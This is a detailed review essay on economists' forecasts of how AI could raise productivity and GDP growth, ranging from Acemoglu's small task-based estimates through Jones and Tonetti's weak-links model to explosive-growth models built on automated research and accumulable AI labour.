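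The OECD's estimates lie mostly between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) adapt Acemoglu's framework to individual industries and consider slow, medium and fast adoption. Their first paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, also used a model in which industries buy from one another, so savings in one lower costs in others. It estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and later estimates are higher. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States, with gains up to 50% smaller in other G7 countries. A later version of the first paper, whose abstract appears in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), gives 0.3 to 0.9.

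### The objection that AI is not a one-time shock

All these economists calculate what happens when AI makes a set of tasks cheaper and businesses gradually adopt it. Critics object that this misses most of what AI might do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu sets out to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. Arnon lists similar gaps in the Penn Wharton forecast, which leaves out changes in product quality, new products, new kinds of work, and any effect of AI on innovation.

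Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why the omissions matter by comparing three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only temporarily. The dynamo and the microscope affected growth for much longer, because the dynamo kept leading to further inventions and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries. In the task formula, AI is like the light bulb. Aghion and Bunel accept that this is true of their own estimate, and say it may be too low because AI could also automate the production of ideas. They don't quantify that effect, and note that although an AI system can propose millions of new materials, laboratories still have to test them. They say their estimate may also be too high, because a few large technology companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out innovative rivals.

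Economists can account for better models by changing the formula's inputs. The low forecasts rely on old evidence, since the writing experiment tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and the exposure ratings date from 2023. Economists at Anthropic made a newer estimate from records of how people use the company's Claude models. According to TIME, they calculated that if businesses took up to ten years to fully adopt the models available at the time, annual growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points for US labour productivity and 1.1 points for TFP. The TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, although both estimates use the same accounting framework, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic's estimate is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Still, it shows that a forecast limited to existing AI need not be tiny.

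*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, models three paths for AI up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center converted the paper's inputs and results to make them comparable with Acemoglu's, and Axios reported the modelled effects on GDP in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

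| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those where businesses use it | Extra TFP growth per year | Rise in GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.12 points | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.51 points | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 2.10 points | 32% |

The modest scenario has almost the same task inputs as Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one comes close to Aghion and Bunel's result. The extreme scenario adds several percentage points to annual GDP growth without any of the missing channels, because AI does nearly a third of all work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues offer the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. The scenarios show that estimated gains are small more because of the inputs than because of Hulten's theorem.

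### Acemoglu's reply

Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter a great deal, but he doubts whether current AI creates them. In his June 2026 interview with Lichtenberg, he called new tasks the "real pathway" to AI that makes workers more valuable, and gave podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded demand for news. He argued that most productivity research looks at easy, well-defined tasks with clear context, and that the economy doesn't have many of them. He described a tool that would help with harder work by finding the best research in a field, without being influenced by the worst, and presenting it accurately for the problem at hand.

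He also points to cost. Automation pays only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker, and a company can use up the saving by spending heavily to fit AI into its operations. For really large gains, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. He agrees with the people who forecast rapid growth that such AI would bring larger gains, but unlike them he doubts that it is near.

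His forecast has hardly changed as AI has improved. In April 2026 he told a Toronto audience that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). According to Digital Today, he said in May that his view had not changed much in two years, although he named AI agents and easier-to-use applications as developments to watch. In June he still forecast a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks.

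By October, in a debate with the economist Joshua Gans collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu accepted that AI models have "impressive capabilities". But he described them as "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that become more likely to fail as people demand more of them. Gans replied that an AI system can be both distorted and superintelligent. The growth forecast depends on whether these failures keep businesses from trusting AI with difficult work. If they do, the share of affected tasks could stay low even as the models become more capable. Otherwise, an exposure estimate from 2023 is badly out of date.

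Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether AI's gains will be small or large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Acemoglu would expect that, but so would forecasters who predict much larger gains later, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

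## The case for large but gradual gains

Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks. Other economists accept that AI may soon do most cognitive work but expect growth to rise slowly. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have built a detailed model of how that could happen, and Ben Moll and Alex Imas have set out the assumptions that double-digit growth would require. Moll and Imas believe that a "capabilities explosion" has already begun, and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They doubt that GDP will also grow explosively, because the economy will still need the work that AI does badly.

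### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still needs four players and about as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories make most goods with far less labour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or people will stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The same happens in any sector where productivity improves slowly. If people still want what the sector produces, it takes a growing share of their spending. This Baumol effect slows growth because the sectors that improve fastest shrink as a share of spending, so by Hulten's theorem their further productivity gains add less to output.

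Computers are the clearest recent case. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Computers spread throughout the economy, but their price fell faster than their use grew. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

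Jones reached a similar conclusion in earlier work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. They wrote that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Weak links are tasks that production cannot do without and that improve slowly. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Improving the rest of the shuttle would not have saved it. Most weak links do less damage. For example, a phone company with a brilliant design still needs chips, factories, shops and customer service.

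Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and Jones notes that their pay has risen, because they do more than read scans. He argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise the worker's wage by making the remaining 25% more valuable. If AI does the whole job, as it may for drivers, the wage falls.

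How much weak links hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. With two kinds of task, the constant-elasticity formula is

Y = (a₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, and a₁ and a₂ reflect how important they are. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂

Suppose AI makes the first kind of task free, so that X₁ becomes infinite. Its term disappears, but output stays finite because the other term remains. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of spending. If the free tasks had accounted for 30% of spending, 1/Y falls by 30% and output rises to 1/(1−0.3), or 1.43 times its old level. Spread over 20 years, this 43% total gain adds about 1.8% a year, and then the boost ends.

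For any elasticity below 1 and any share of spending s, Jones and Tonetti show that making the tasks free multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the results for three elasticities.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
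| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% or less if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 or below. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they estimate accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all cognitive work free would raise output by about 19%.

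The gains grow sharply towards the right and the bottom of the table. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, even for a small share of spending. As the share approaches 100%, the last few tasks matter most. With σ at 0.5, freeing the first half of spending doubles output, while raising the share from 95% to 99% multiplies output by five. Two people who agree about nearly everything AI will do could therefore still disagree enormously about output if only one of them expects people to keep doing a small set of essential tasks.

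Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and two recent studies give estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ, because they capture both substitution between tasks and firms moving tasks from people to machines. The falling income share of computers also points to a value below 1. But all this evidence comes from earlier machines, and the elasticity could be higher with AI if it helps businesses redesign production so that they need less of the hard tasks.

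The simple formula also leaves out a potentially large gain. It holds the amount of the remaining tasks fixed, even though automation would release many of the workers and machines that did the automated tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). Output in the 30% example would then double, growing about 3.6% a year over 20 years, and free cognitive work would raise output by 78% instead of 19%. Few accountants can quickly become electricians or nurses, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to the long run.

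The economy could also invest its gains in more AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Automating the same share of tasks can thus produce a modest one-off gain or very fast growth, depending on whether the extra output is invested in more AI.

### Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation

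Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks and lets the economy invest. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when they cost the same as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people did.

Jones and Tonetti estimated what share of tasks machines did in each past decade. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining the estimates with official data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

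They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but existing types of machine had kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in business TFP up to 2023 would not have occurred. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. In their account, better machines keep growth higher for long only if machines also take on new tasks.

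In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If firms automated tasks at only half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. An overestimate would also make the model's predictions too fast, since faster automation in the past leads to faster acceleration later.

### The futures the model produces

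To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. They simulate one version in which machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The table shows the March 2026 results.

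| Result | Historical pattern continues | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

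The often-quoted claim that automation will make output only 4% higher by 2040 comes from the January draft, which also gave a gain of 19% by 2060. Both gains are relative to a path of steady growth, so the economy in 2040 would be much more than 4% larger than today's. The 2060 figure fell to 13% in March, then rose to 15% in slides Jones presented in May. Growth in the faster version was also higher in May, reaching 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti issued another version through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

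Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and under the historical pattern growth very slowly approaches 19% a year. Under that pattern, all three cases look almost identical for the next 75 years, so economists might not be able to tell from data in the coming decades which one the economy is in.

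The dates in the faster version need care because Jones and Tonetti start it in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the US did not have. This version shows what would happen if the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry, which it has not done so far. Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. That leaves a wide range, from growth few people would notice to growth near the 10 to 15% that Amodei has suggested.

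Jones makes the argument for a wider audience in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He describes two futures for the next 25 to 30 years, one in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which it only helps keep growth at 2%. He finds both plausible and expects something in between. According to 冷眸's Chinese translation, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. In his May slides, he wrote, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organized by the US defence research agency DARPA more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

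According to the translation, Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from June 30, after finishing the article. So neither distance from the AI industry nor a belief that AI will stall can explain why he expects gradual gains.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas are more optimistic about the next 15 years than Jones and Tonetti's historical case would suggest. They call growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline, though not a forecast, and consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is roughly twice the recent US growth rate and well above what the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even with rapid AI progress.

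They do not think economic theory rules out an explosion. A textbook growth model can produce one once machines replace labour. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are too few people to use it. If machines can do the work themselves, that limit goes away and the economy can grow by building more of them. But Moll and Imas argue that models of this kind give double-digit growth only if five assumptions all hold:

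1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas give no probabilities for the five assumptions. If each had a 70% chance of holding and all were independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five hold. But the assumptions are related. AI that can automate most research could probably also automate much other work, so the joint chance may be higher than 17%.

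Double-digit growth also probably doesn't need every item on the list. Explosive progress in research would make fast growth easier, but Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces explosive growth without it, by adding AI workers. A cyberattack that destroyed 2% of output would hardly matter in an economy growing by 15%, although repeated attacks could discourage firms from using AI at all.

The most important assumption is that automation will happen quickly across the economy, which depends on more than whether AI can do individual tasks. New technology usually spreads slowly, partly because firms have to reorganize around it. Imas and his co-authors have since distinguished the threshold at which AI becomes competent at individual tasks from the one at which it can coordinate work within firms, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). An AI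 system could cross the first and still leave managers to fit its work together.

### What people will want to buy

Even quick automation adds less to growth if people spend their new income on things AI does not make cheap. Moll and Imas list candidates including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", whose value depends on another person providing them. For example, many people would rather have a human teach their child, even if a machine taught just as well. AI also cannot create more land or natural resources, as the blog Conversable Economist points out.

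In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026) argues that most studies of AI are about how much more the economy could produce, and few are about what the extra output would be for. She compares AI to artificial light. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second. Electricity became essential to almost everything, yet generating it now accounts for only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing for 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while trust, human relationships and handmade goods become more valuable.

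A technology that makes up a small share of GDP today may still have contributed a lot while it was spreading. Electricity's share is small partly because electricity became so cheap, and productivity grew faster in the decades when factories were adopting it. Coyle's examples are better evidence that the boost from AI will eventually fade than that it will be small.

Under the weak-links formula, such preferences still leave room for large growth. Suppose people insist on human work for goods that account for 5% of today's spending, and machines supply everything else without limit. Output would rise to 3.6 times its old level if σ is 0.3, or 20 times if σ is 0.5. Even the smaller gain, spread over ten years, would mean growth of almost 14% a year. A preference for human work limits how rich the economy can eventually become, but the case for gradual gains over the next decade depends much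 more on how slowly machines take over the other 95%.

Another common worry is that automation could leave too few customers, because workers who lose their wages cannot buy what the machines produce. Imas takes this worry seriously in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and notes that he found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind the forecasts on Cunningham's list. The usual answer is that the income goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it. Investment also counts towards GDP, so GDP can keep rising while consumers buy a smaller share of it.

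That answer may not hold indefinitely. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the market for consumer goods. AI developers ultimately earn their returns from that market, so they could have less reason to innovate. On this argument, growth could slow during an AI boom even if the technology keeps working, provided that owners invest most of their gains rather than spend them.

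### Objections to the weak-links model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a reasonable account of past automation. He doubts it will change the minds of people who expect explosive growth, because a growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. He proposes several changes that would bring the model closer to what AI may do.

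Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't let researchers aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Companies, however, have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back, and the Baumol effect strengthens those reasons because bottlenecks take a growing share of spending. But companies had the same reasons in the past. Health care, teaching and construction have been large and expensive for decades, and the historical data already include firms' efforts to automate them. Coey's objection would change the forecast much only if AI made targeted research considerably more successful than it has been.

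Jones and Tonetti use past data to set how much each round of research adds and how much harder new ideas become to find. Coey thinks AI might change these numbers by helping scientists search and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. A model fitted to the last 70 years would miss that change. He also points out that the model has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. The "Moore's Law everywhere" version answers part of this criticism, because it lets machines improve much faster than they have across the economy as a whole. But it leaves the difficulty of research unchanged, so it may still underestimate growth if AI transforms science.

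Coey's most direct challenge is to the model's treatment of the supply of workers. In the model, people hold back growth because their numbers and abilities increase slowly. Coey suggests adding digital workers, which investors could multiply much as they build machines. If these workers could do the bottleneck tasks, they would remove the main drag on growth.

Adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model changes less than one might expect, because its machines can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, and a digital worker is in effect a very capable machine. Digital workers can relieve a shortage of programmers or lawyers, but software alone cannot rewire a house or help a confused patient through the night, two tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. The calculation for cognitive work shows roughly what digital workers could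 add on their own. Unlimited free cognitive labour raises output by between 19% and 78% when σ is 0.3, depending on how well displaced workers move to other jobs. These gains are large, but they would not sustain explosive growth unless digital workers also sped up the automation of physical work.

Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines never work on a task together. An AI assistant might make a nurse better at nursing, which would strengthen a weak link without replacing the nurse. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this by splitting a half-automated task into smaller ones, some done by machines and some by people. But in their model, the machine never makes the person better at the human part. Coey doesn't calculate how much his changes would add to growth, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

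Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest simulation, and attributes almost all of the difference to robots. It argues that if general-purpose robots can do human work by around 2030, people will no longer be the weak links, and the historical rate of automation will be a poor guide to the future. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. The post adds that tasks that resist automation, such as caring for people with dementia or playing professional sport, may not hold back growth led by investment, because they may not be needed to build more factories and robots.

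Jones and Tonetti's model supports part of the blogger's argument, since growth in the model explodes once machines can do every task. But the blogger goes too far in saying that the elasticity stops mattering when people are no longer the bottleneck. The same post expects other limits, such as energy, to remain after 2030. If robots are plentiful and electricity is scarce, the elasticity still determines how much output another million robots can add.

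## The case for explosive growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, but they treat full automation as a distant limit. Tom Davidson, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead ask how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots could do nearly all the work that people do now.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI automates nearly all work, explosive growth by 2100 is "about as likely as not", which they define as a chance of 33% to 66%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory and gives no odds. Davidson is more cautious, giving explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he puts the chance of its arriving in time above 30%. Multiplying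 the two gives roughly a one in ten chance of explosive growth this century. All these odds cover the period to 2100, so they lend little support to a forecast of 30% growth in the 2030s.

Two mechanisms produce explosive growth. When machines can replace workers, an economy can expand by building more machines. Machines that can do research also improve technology, and the resulting economic gains fund more research.

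### When labour stops being scarce

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, because a country can invest part of its output in making more of them. Labour in rich countries is not, because people no longer have more children when they get richer. AI that could replace workers would make labour accumulable.

In the simplest version of this idea, output is proportional to capital. Each year the economy saves a share s of its output Y and turns it into new capital, while a share δ of the existing capital K wears out. The growth rate is then

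growth = s × (Y/K) − δ

Suppose the economy saves 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or 3.3%. If it yields a full unit, growth is 20%. The table also shows growth at a higher saving rate, and the yield that an economy saving 25% would need to grow by 30%.

| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
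|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 51% |

The US economy is close to the top row. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, it used about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital to produce about $20 trillion of output in 2019, a yield of 0.29 per dollar of capital. If machines replaced all those workers but the yield stayed the same, the economy would grow by about 2% a year with 25% saving. For explosive growth, the machines would also have to be cheap and productive enough to pay for themselves within about a year.

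Trammell and Korinek describe the yield as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. While the yield stays the same, growth is steady, though it may be fast. If better technology raises the yield, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

### How cheap the machines must be

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate what an AI worker could cost if the economy is to grow by more than 30% a year without any technological progress. In their model, the limit is

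cost per AI worker = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that matching it with 2023 hardware would cost about $15,000. At that price, explosive growth would require the economy to save 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done. If the machines wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would be 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

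The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would exceed 80%. But that rate falls as computing gets cheaper. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, a pace that would make computing 16 times cheaper in a decade, and AI software might come to use computing power better than the brain does. Cheap computing could therefore make AI office workers affordable long before AI builders or nurses, which would also need robots.

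Erdil and Besiroglu concede another weakness, which is that AI workers don't consume what they produce. Doubling the number of people would double both output and the number of consumers, so living standards would stay the same. Output from AI workers has to raise the living standards of the people who already exist, and at some point those people need better goods, not just more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu agree with Davidson that output could rise enormously just by bringing everyone up to the living standard of today's rich, but they expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI cannot speed up research.

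Trammell and Korinek add that full automation could eventually become profitable even if robots never get cheaper. If wages keep rising and the price of a robot stays the same, firms will at some point prefer the robot. So if machines can do all work, even at a high price, full automation is likely in the long run, but this argument doesn't establish when it would happen.

Growth could also pass 30% a year for a while before automation is complete. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if this took ten years, but only 12% if it took 40. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument because it assumes a nearly unlimited supply of machine labour. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100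 million simulated workers.

### Research that pays for more research

Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

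Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/φ times as fast as R. Economists call λ/φ the returns to research, r. In the long run, 1% more research effort raises the level of technology by r%.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated these returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r value of 0.32 from this work. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, so with r at 0.32 technology improves by about 1.7% a year.

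Research then has to be combined with production. Let output be

Y = A × K^d

where d is capital's exponent, so that 1% more capital raises output by d%. Suppose output rises by 1% and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it in capital and research. Capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds d% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, which eventually adds r%. An initial gain of 1% has led to a further gain of (r + d)%. If that sum is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the one before, and growth fades unless the population keeps growing. If

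r + d > 1

each round is larger than the one before, and growth accelerates.

Capital's exponent is about a third today, so the sum of that exponent and r is about 0.65 and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines could fully replace workers, doubling the number of machines would double output, so the exponent would be 1 and the sum 1.32. With r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for the exponent, d, is 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if scarce land or energy reduced the gains from adding machines, as long as doubling the machines still raised output by at least 60%.

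The threshold determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30%. In a rough calculation from Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, if machines replace labour completely and researchers never duplicate each other's work, the growth rate rises by about 18% each time output doubles. Growth starting at 3.3% would then take more than a century to reach 30%, while growth starting at 20% would take about seven years. If returns to research are as low as Bloom and colleagues found, research feedback cannot make up for expensive machines within a few decades.

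Some historical evidence supports the idea that more people produce more ideas. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from each other for thousands of years. The larger a region's population was in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, without exception. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have led Australia partly because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

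### If AI automates research first

AI may be able to do computer-based research well before robots can build houses. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would probably not cause explosive growth. If production still needs people and machines are poor substitutes for them, the returns to research have to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of those returns, automating research would only raise long-run technology growth from about a third to half the rate of population growth.

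Growth could still surge for some years. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge could also speed up development of the robots needed to automate production, and the faster growth would then last.

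The returns may also be higher for AI than for people. Companies can copy the AI that does the best research, whereas a country that trains more scientists has to recruit less talented ones. Allowing for that decline in average ability raises the estimate for the US economy to about 0.6. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a person can, and coordinate better than thousands of people.

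Computing has had much better returns than the economy as a whole. Chips improved about five times as fast as the chip research workforce grew, which implies returns of about 5 if chipmakers gained nothing from other industries. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares progress in AI software with growth in the number of people working on it, and concludes that progress has probably been faster, which would put the returns above 1. It argues that AI able to fully automate its own development could then produce far better systems within months, even without more computing power.

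Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each part of the loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. They don't cover GDP.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect AI research to the rest of the economy. In their model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not it reaches 30%. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated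 fast enough.

The model goes beyond Trammell and Korinek's conclusion about automating research alone, because it assumes AI has the high returns seen in software and allows the benefits to spread. Its six-year result depends on those returns lasting, which they might not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research may run short of computing power for experiments and data for training. Trammell and Korinek raise a similar possibility for the whole economy. If technology improves partly through experience with making and using things, even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to produce more of that experience.

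The mathematics may also exaggerate how sudden an explosion would be. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the standard equation gives either ordinary exponential growth or growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date. Other equations give growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite. AI could reach infinite capability by a fixed date only if the time needed to build each successor shrank towards zero. That cannot happen if every new generation needs a few months of training and testing, however large the improvements are.

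Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. His argument therefore casts more doubt on the dates that such models produce than on the case for explosive growth, since an economy can grow by 30% a year without any infinity. He also notes that these models usually measure how cheaply AI does the work of a human researcher. An AI system that became more intelligent as well as cheaper might improve faster than the models predict.

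### Objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons explosive growth might not follow even if AI can do most work. For each reason, the table gives their main reply and their estimate of the chance that it would prevent explosive growth.

| Possible obstacle | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Countries would gain too much from AI to restrain it together for decades | 10–33% |
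| Scarce land, energy or capital | Output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran out | 10–33% |
| Slow automation of hard tasks | Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains | 10–33% |
| AI that does not reliably do what people intend | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people | 10–33% |
| GDP statistics that miss the gains | Revisions to past figures show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
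| Research that is harder than expected | Adding AI workers can raise output without new ideas | 1–10% |
| A preference for human-made goods | Machines could still make most of what people buy | 1–10% |
| The record of earlier technologies | None of them could replace human labour in general | 1–10% |
| Laws of physics | The economy is still very far from these limits | 1–10% |

If the nine obstacles were independent, these ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue for about even odds because they expect the obstacles to be correlated. For example, intelligence powerful enough to get round an energy shortage could probably also solve hard research problems. This argument is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend on a judgement about how useful intelligence is in general, which their models assume and do not test.

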